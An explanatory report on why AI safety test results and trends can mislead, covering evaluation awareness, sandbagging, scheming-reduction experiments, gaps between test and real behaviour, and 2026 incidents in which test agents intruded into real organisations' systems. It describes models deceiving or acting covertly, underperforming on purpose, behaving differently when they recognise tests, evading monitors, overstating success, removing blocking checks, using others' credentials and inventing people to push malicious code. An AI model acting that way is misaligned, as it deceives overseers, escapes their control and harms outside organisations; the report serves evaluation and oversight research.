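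Because a developer can't spend several weeks testing every such change, it could run a short, fixed set of behaviour tests each time and keep the full round for major versions. The short set should include subjects the update was not meant to affect, since that is where emergent misalignment appears. Three hundred independent prompts would usually be enough to reveal a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 5%, because the expected number of harmful answers would go from three to fifteen. They would be far too few to detect a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand conversations.

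Companies that build products on someone else's model may also not know when it changes. Chen and colleagues complained that OpenAI's updates were opaque. Customers could choose a fixed snapshot of a model, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that OpenAI kept each one for only a few months. Such companies therefore still need to test on a regular schedule. A customer who asks the same questions every week will discover an unannounced change after half a week on average, but may never discover it by waiting for an announcement.

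Counting model versions also misses changes in the model's surroundings, such as new tools or more computation. AISI found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computation during a test, and that this also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. As computation gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford runs that the original evaluators could not.

How people use a model may also change. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone formatting a spreadsheet. A list of model versions would not show this shift because it was not a release. A developer could track the share of conversations devoted to each kind of use and retest when a share passes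 a set level.

### Models that keep learning after release

Counting versions assumes that the developer freezes the model between them. Today's leading models do not change their parameters in response to conversations. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is looking up stored text. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, considers what would happen under continual learning, in which a model's parameters change while people use it. In January 2026 it judged that continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was still some way off. Businesses have strong reasons to want it, because a coding assistant whose parameters are frozen will repeat a mistake however many times users correct it.

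AIGI's example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware in testing. After release, it learns from what satisfies its users. Some users it refuses reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. It might also lose its safety training, since neural networks generally overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new.

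This looks more like wear than like a new version, since each step is tiny. To apply the drift argument here, an operator could measure the testing interval in conversations, but would need a reliable limit on the rate of drift. For example, if refusals of harmful requests fell by at most 0.1 percentage points per million conversations, a margin of two points would last for at least twenty million conversations. But the rate would depend on who was using the model and what they rewarded, and either could change within days. The drift could also change direction.

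AIGI suggests drift bounds, which would require a new test whenever a model had changed by a set amount from the version evaluators approved. Emergent misalignment is a reason to distrust the most obvious measure, the change in the parameters, because a small amount of training can alter behaviour broadly. Measuring behaviour directly would be better, but AIGI warns that a model that learns from every interaction may also learn from the tests and become good at passing them.

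A simpler arrangement would be to let one copy of the model learn while users keep talking to a frozen one. The developer would test the learning copy at intervals, without letting it learn from the tests, and release it only if it passed. Users would wait longer for improvements, perhaps a week instead of a minute, and evaluators would again have a fixed version to test.

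## Models that recognise tests: when improving scores cannot be read as improving behaviour

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it is frozen and cannot learn from its tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model might notice that a web page looks synthetic, or that an obstacle seems designed to tempt it, and then behave the way the evaluators seem to want. If each new version recognises more tests than the last, safety scores can keep improving while behaviour in real use stays the same or gets worse.

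### What awareness does to a trend

The observed failure rate is a weighted average:

observed failure rate = (share of runs where the model recognises the test × failure rate in those runs) + (share where it does not × failure rate in those runs)

Suppose that a model never fails when it recognises a test, and that its second version recognises many more tests than its first:

| Version | Tests recognised | Failures in recognised tests | Failures in other tests | Observed failure rate |
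|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| Second, if behaviour is unchanged | 80% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Second, if behaviour is worse | 80% | 0% | 20% | 4% |

The observed rate falls from 8% to 2% even though the model behaves as before when it does not recognise the test. Outside recognised tests, its rate stays at the 10% threshold throughout, but the margin calculated from the observed rate grows from two percentage points to eight. Under the interval formula, leaving response time aside, the operator could then wait four times as long between tests. If the model's rate outside recognised tests had instead doubled over the same period, the observed rate would still have halved.

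An evaluator who knew what share of the tests the model had recognised could correct the score. If the model never fails in recognised tests, its failure rate elsewhere is the observed rate divided by the unrecognised share. With an observed rate of 2% and 80% of tests recognised, that is 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%. But as the recognised share rises, the correction becomes very sensitive to errors in estimating it. If the model had really recognised 90% of the tests, the same 2% would imply a failure rate of 20%.

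A run of passes is also weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. By the rule of three, 200 independent passes put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5%. If the model recognised 160 of those tests, only the other 40 passes are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and they put the bound for that behaviour at about 7%. Repeating the same tests more often would not help much, just as looking more often through the small openings at Davis-Besse would not have helped much.

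### The anti-scheming experiment of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment in which safety training greatly improved two models' test results but also made the models more aware of being tested. The researchers were studying scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

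OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of principles before acting. The principles begin with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and added examples to stop the models from refusing normal requests.

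In more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. On a separate set of realistic ChatGPT conversations, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods. It does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller, but names awareness of being tested as one possible reason.

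The researchers edited the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. This is better evidence than comparing unedited runs with and without such remarks, because the scenarios a model is more likely to recognise as tests may also be easier to pass.

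Awareness probably does not account for all of the improvement. Suppose that o3 had recognised 20% of the tests before the training and taken no covert action in any of them. It would have needed to recognise about 97.5% of the tests afterwards for better recognition alone to cut the overall rate from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI claims only that awareness could explain some of the reduction, which seems right. But an operator cannot tell how much margin the training gained without knowing how large that part is.

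The researchers also took a safety-trained model and trained it further for performance alone. Its covert actions increased again, according to The Decoder. Even a fully accurate test result would therefore be a poor reason to skip testing after the next round of training.

### Awareness without safety training

Developers can make a model more aware of tests without meaning to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined an earlier stage of o3's development, before safety training, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment test runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though OpenAI had not trained it on such tests.

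If o3 never misbehaved when it recognised a test, this rise alone would have cut its observed failure rate by about a fifth. But in many of the scenarios, misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased. A model that recognises a test may still misjudge what the evaluators want, or act without regard to it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. In one scenario that gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act honestly for honest reasons or had learned to stop writing down its suspicions.

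### Spoken and unspoken awareness

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the apparent trend in awareness depends on how evaluators measure it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests that AISI ran for Anthropic's system card on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

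A more direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, as The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. All the models guessed "test" too often. A model that called everything a test would recognise every test, so evaluators also need to know how often a model mistakes real use for a test.

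When researchers count how often a model's chain of thought mentions being tested, they usually have another model do the counting, and changing that judge can change the trend. A reader of Bharadwaj's *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* suspected that a change of judge had contributed to a sudden rise in awareness during training, but Bharadwaj replied that the same judge had scored every stage. The post builds on work by Goodfire and AISI, who found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

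Anthropic accepts that its own counts may be too low. Its 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in an open statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

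Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. That makes coordinated deception unlikely for now, but a model that games tests only to score well can distort a trend just as badly.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test may do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's Risk Report says that a person could instruct a model to do this, or that the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

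Sandbagging makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task rises from 40% to 60% between two versions, but the second version deliberately fails 30% of its runs. The evaluators see a rise from 40% to 42%. Extrapolating from that, they would expect the model to take nineteen more versions to reach an 80% threshold, when at the true rate it would take one. Cheating has the opposite effect and can inflate measures such as METR's time horizons.

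Schoen and Nitishinskaya let o3 learn that a high score would block its deployment, then tested it on questions. It misbehaved in 1.7% of runs at the end of capabilities training and in 10.8% as the released model. It also reasoned about the evaluation more as capabilities training went on. They did not see the same growth in a variant where a low score would block deployment, so it seems to have depended on the incentive to underperform.

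### Models that behaved better in real work

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. All six behaved worse in the tests than in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test of whether models heed warnings they meet while working. Their success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

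The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. To check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose substantially raised their success rate, and telling them the wrong one substantially lowered it.

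This seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment, in which inserted remarks about testing improved behaviour. The results can both be true if the purpose of a scheming test is easier to guess. When a situation looks like a test of honesty, the right response is clear, whereas an odd warning in a file can reasonably be read in two ways.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, draws on this study. As RBC-Ukraine summarises it, models that engaged in more metagaming heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. It could therefore be reasonable for an operator to treat a single test result as erring on the side of caution and wait longer before testing again, but this does not make the trend reliable. The gap varies from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so two models that heed warnings equally well in real work could score 27 points apart in the test.

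Models can also get better at guessing a run's purpose. If a new version guessed the right purpose in ten more runs out of every hundred and the wrong one in ten fewer, its score would rise by nearly four points, going by the success rates above, with no change in how it behaves in real work. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests and real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

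Training can also reverse the bias. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but still refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet. It agreed to such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. If this model became better at recognising tests, its results would get worse and could set off a false alarm.

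### Whether repairs restore a comparable series

OpenAI's December publication compares three ways of measuring alignment: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, the audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Auditing is good at finding hidden failures, but the number found doesn't show how often failures occur. It depends on the auditors' methods, access and resources, so it may rise only because the auditors have improved.

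OpenAI warns that an environment which one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. This weakens the case for fixed tests, which otherwise seem the best basis for a trend because every version faces the same tasks. If that happens, the evaluator has to choose between an old test that the new model recognises and a new test with no history. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommended in November 2026 using new and varied test data, so that models cannot pass by remembering the questions. Changing the data in this way also leaves the evaluator without earlier results on the same test.

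One remedy is to run the new test on an old version as well. Suppose the old version failed 8% of the old test and fails 12% of the new one. If its successor fails 9% of the new test, the fair comparison is between 12% and 9%, which is an improvement, because the 8% came from a different test. But this works only if both versions are equally likely to recognise the new test as a test. The evaluator needs to measure how often each version does so and, if the rates differ, treat the comparison with caution.

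Making a test look realistic may also only stop the model from saying that it recognises the test. Ivanov, who designs such tests, found that the realism measures in Petri, an automated testing tool, were good at reducing such statements, but that Needham's classification method still detected a difference. He says that in his own tests, called LURE, models could not tell the transcripts from real ones. OpenAI built tests from incidents in its internal use of a long-running model, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. A trend in test scores needs this kind of check against real use, although in this case the developer was assessing its own work.

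Replaying real conversations can make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, against almost 100% of traditional evaluations. Since the rates for replays and real conversations are so close, test recognition should distort the results very little.

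The replays may not be precise enough to show a trend. When OpenAI compared its predictions with what happened after release, they were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. If a replay predicts ten failures per 100,000 messages, the true figure could easily be 7 or 15, so a predicted fall from 12 to 10 between versions is weak evidence of improvement. But OpenAI can check each prediction after release, much as a drug company checks an extrapolated shelf life, and learn how far to trust the next one.

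OpenAI also tried assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous version, which is what an operator does when relying on an old result. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays did substantially better than this assumption. The comparison is somewhat biased against the old results because it covers only cases in which they were badly wrong, but those are the cases in which waiting to retest would be dangerous.

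Users' requests change over time, so replays need two sets of conversations. A fixed set, replayed with every version, shows whether the model has changed. A recent set shows how it will behave with today's users. AI agents are harder to replay because their tools must respond realistically. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using the original files and past responses, and a judge could then hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. Outside evaluators can replay public conversations, but the average error was larger with these, a factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

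Researchers can also interfere with test awareness inside the network. Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6 by suppressing an internal pattern associated with being tested, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more often. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the change. With the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did in its normal state. This does not establish that the newer model was worse, because Opus 4.5 might also have misbehaved more under the same treatment.

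To produce a comparable series, Anthropic would have to suppress test awareness in every version and publish the failure rates with and without suppression. A widening gap would show that ordinary scores were becoming less trustworthy. One commenter in the same discussion noted that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment tests this way. Because each version has different parameters, researchers must also find the pattern again each time, and they cannot be sure they have suppressed the same share of awareness as before. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that training a model against such internal measurements may teach it to evade them, so a developer that wants to continue the series should not use them in training.

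Observing real use avoids artificial tests, but the results arrive after people have begun to rely on the model. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents for Transluce. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2% of sessions. The sampling error at that size is only about 0.3 percentage points, so a repeat study with as many sessions could detect a rise from 2% to 3%. A fall in recorded monitor evasion would be harder to interpret, because the count would also fall if agents became better at evading monitoring.

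## Rare failures after long clean records: the AI testing incidents of 2026

The 8,600 coding sessions Zhang examined were enough to measure misbehaviour that occurs in one session in fifty. If a model misbehaved once in 50,000 sessions, a sample that size would contain no example 84% of the time. An operator who wants to test less often because months have passed without a serious failure therefore has to show that the record is long enough to contain one and that someone would have noticed it. In July 2026 Anthropic found three previously unnoticed serious failures in its own records.

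### A record that nobody had searched

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April.

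Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, and neither company knew about it until the review. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents within about a day.

No outsider had reported the incidents either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. If each organisation had a 10% chance of noticing and complaining, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three did, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system is safe.

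In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the number of known incidents had been zero until late July.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that few serious incidents remain undetected, because a search that finds all the known cases probably has a high detection rate. But a Claude model was judging other Claude models' transcripts, and Anthropic found that one type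 of monitor it had built would have missed the incident that most worried the company. The monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

### Why one in 47,000 is the wrong rate

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. This happens to be the upper bound that the rule of three would have given if Anthropic had searched all the runs and found no incidents, so even a clean record of that length could not have excluded the rate it found.

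If the runs were independent, three incidents would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. That range is wide, but the choice of what to count matters far more:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Six runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Three incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Four incidents in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is about 2,500 times lower than the middle one, although it is based on one more incident. Anthropic had added only transcripts in which this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible.

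The runs were not independent either. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular traced the incidents disclosed by its customers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, to the same underlying issue in what it called "a single evaluation scenario". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several intrusions a single incident. He is right if the purpose is to count the organisations harmed. Anthropic's account, however, describes a different fictional scenario for each of the three incidents in its July report, which conflicts with Irregular's claim of a single scenario.

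The disagreement matters less for estimating risk than it seems to, because both companies agree that the incidents had a common cause. Anthropic says that all four occurred in environments from the same partner, with a connection that should have been closed. The risk was concentrated in the runs that used this faulty set-up, and including the other runs mainly lowers the calculated incident rate.

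In the incident with four runs, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs but tried to get into the real domain in a handful. It gives no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that 200 of Anthropic's runs had used a faulty set-up and produced all six intrusions. The failure rate would be 3% in that set-up and zero elsewhere. Another 200 runs in the faulty set-up would produce about six more intrusions, whereas at the rate pooled across all runs, fewer than one in a hundred batches of 200 would contain any.

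A shared evaluator also weakens comparisons between companies. If three developers each report a clean year but rent test environments from the same supplier, their records support one another less than they appear to, because one mistake by the supplier can affect all three without any of them noticing.

To calculate a useful rate, an evaluator has to know which runs used the faulty set-up. A commentary in SC Media argues that testing companies should keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment and what the network allowed the model to reach, so that customers can find out whether a fault discovered later affected their tests. Evaluators could use the same record to count the runs that belong in the denominator.

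### Ten runs out of 122

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

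Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, 8.2% of the runs went wrong, about 1,900 times the share in Anthropic's review. The internet connection probably explains much of the gap. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while the access in Anthropic's tests was accidental, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. The models in Anthropic's tests had also been told that they had no access. The safeguards do not explain the gap, because both organisations had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

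The two counts also differ because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. AISI's runs all used one difficult challenge, and in some of them a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. More than a third of the runs used Mythos 5, the model that misbehaved most. The instructions named the networks in scope, according to OpenAI, but AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the open internet.

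AISI's ten runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. The institute says that most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. The true failure rate under these conditions could therefore be well above or below 8%. The 44 clean runs of the other five models are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

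Even so, Anthropic's pooled rate would not have predicted AISI's results. At six bad runs in 141,006, the expected number among AISI's 122 runs is 0.005. A record gathered mostly in closed environments could not show what the models would do with an open connection, however many runs it contained. Similarly, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, less capable models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

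AISI found its problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, which happened to catch a side effect of one agent's behaviour. Neither organisation had people or software monitoring these tests for this kind of misbehaviour as they ran.

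### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The newest of the three models in Anthropic's July report, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic counted this as a reason for cautious optimism. It later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and on most of these attempts the model kept attacking, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

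Evaluators need many runs from the same starting point to estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, because a single run shows only what it did once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each query, it estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time an evaluator tries it may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

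Users will send far more queries than any evaluator, and some of those queries will be more dangerous than anything in the test. The researchers therefore want to know how the most dangerous query gets worse as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

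ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions follows a Gumbel pattern, in which this relationship is close to a straight line. To forecast the worst query among *n*, the researchers set the share to 1/*n* and read the score off the line.

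The straight line has a simple consequence. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that an evaluator measures 1,000 queries and that this factor is three quarters:

| Most dangerous query among | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
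| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

Here the powers of ten fall from 8 to 6, then to 4.5 and about 3.4. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, someone who sends 100,000 queries may find one that works once in 2,400 attempts.

The method also allows for many small risks that add up. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer is

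1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of 19 substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

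The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute difference was under two percentage points, which makes these errors less alarming. But a developer who relied on a single forecast could still be badly misled about a rare failure.

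The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate would encourage a developer to wait too long. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time and was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Most queries are harmless, so a curve fitted to all of them describes the dangerous ones badly.

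In a second experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions given to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. They predicted the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of about 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on the questions where nothing in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. Forecasts matter for these questions because the developer has not already seen the failure.

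The experiments extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect that the line could be extended that far, but checking would take billions of queries. Even a thousandfold extrapolation goes far beyond what drug regulators allow in Q1E, which limits shelf life to twice the period covered by data.

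The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. The researchers did not study what happens when the two differ, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for models. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models made safety decisions differently in tests and in comparable real work, and OpenAI has begun to track that gap directly. If a model behaves differently in tests, even test queries identical to users' requests will give the wrong elicitation probabilities unless the model mistakes them for real use.

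The 2026 incidents show how much this assumption matters. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. At a rate of 80%, two independent runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour. Yet Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning, because none combined mixed signs of reality and simulation with a task that had no permitted solution. The model was very likely to misbehave in a situation the evaluators had not thought of, and extrapolating from test results in other situations would not have revealed this.

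Jones and colleagues suggest avoiding part of this problem by applying the method to live queries. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk, which would give a testing interval measured in queries. In the example above, a developer unwilling to accept any query with more than a 1 in 32,000 chance of causing harm would have to check again after 10,000 queries, ten times as many as it had tested. New kinds of query would enter the record as people began to send them, although the first dangerous one could still cause harm before the next forecast.

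### When to stop sampling

Estimating small probabilities takes many runs, and evaluators often lack the time or model access to do them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap. In Anthropic's incidents, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one scenario a hundred times would have taken at least about 1,000 hours.

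AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program designed to use these runs where they are most useful. Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each task. This wastes runs on tasks whose results are already clear and may leave too few for the rest. As results come in, optstop recalculates the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It stops the test when that range is narrow enough or when further results no longer change it. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned length.

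These stopping rules could be dangerous for rare events. After a hundred trials without a success on a hacking task, a 95% range for the success rate might run from zero to 3%. An evaluator who wanted a range three percentage points wide would stop there. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in those hundred trials. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. The same precaution makes sense for a behaviour evaluation, where the rare event is a harmful action.

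In AISI's experiments, Optstop cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The experiments used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, so an evaluator looking for one failure in ten thousand runs should expect a much smaller reduction. The benefit may be that runs saved on easy questions can be used on rare and serious ones. Neither Optstop nor more repetitions of the existing scenarios can reveal a scenario that is missing from the test.

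### When more frequent testing does not help

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, an evaluator needs about three divided by the failure rate in independent runs, which is the rule of three read backwards. A test the size of AISI's would do well on common failures and badly on rare ones:

| True failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that 122 runs show one |
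|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 35 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 11% |
| 1 in 47,000 | 141,000 | 0.3% |

A small test is enough to detect a failure that occurs once in twelve runs. The main danger is then that the next version of the model will behave differently, so the evaluator should be concerned with how often to test. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, repeating the 122-run test every month instead of every quarter raises the chance of seeing it during the quarter from 11% to 31%. This gain comes only from the added runs, since a single test of 366 runs would give the same chance if the model did not change.

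Sample size is therefore the main limit when a round of testing has far fewer independent runs than three divided by the highest failure rate the operator can accept. If a developer expects a million agent runs a month and wants at most one serious failure in that time, it would need about three million clean runs to show that the failure rate is low enough. Ten clean rounds of 122 runs would provide only 1,220, and the developer could not simply add them together if the model had changed between rounds. Testing twice as often would add too few runs to make much difference.

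The number of different scenarios can limit what testing finds more than the number of runs does. Suppose one scenario in 500 brings out a dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who runs 50 scenarios 2,000 times each gets 100,000 results but has less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous scenario. With 1,500 different scenarios run only twice each, the chance is 95%, provided the behaviour appears as readily as it did in Anthropic's simulation.
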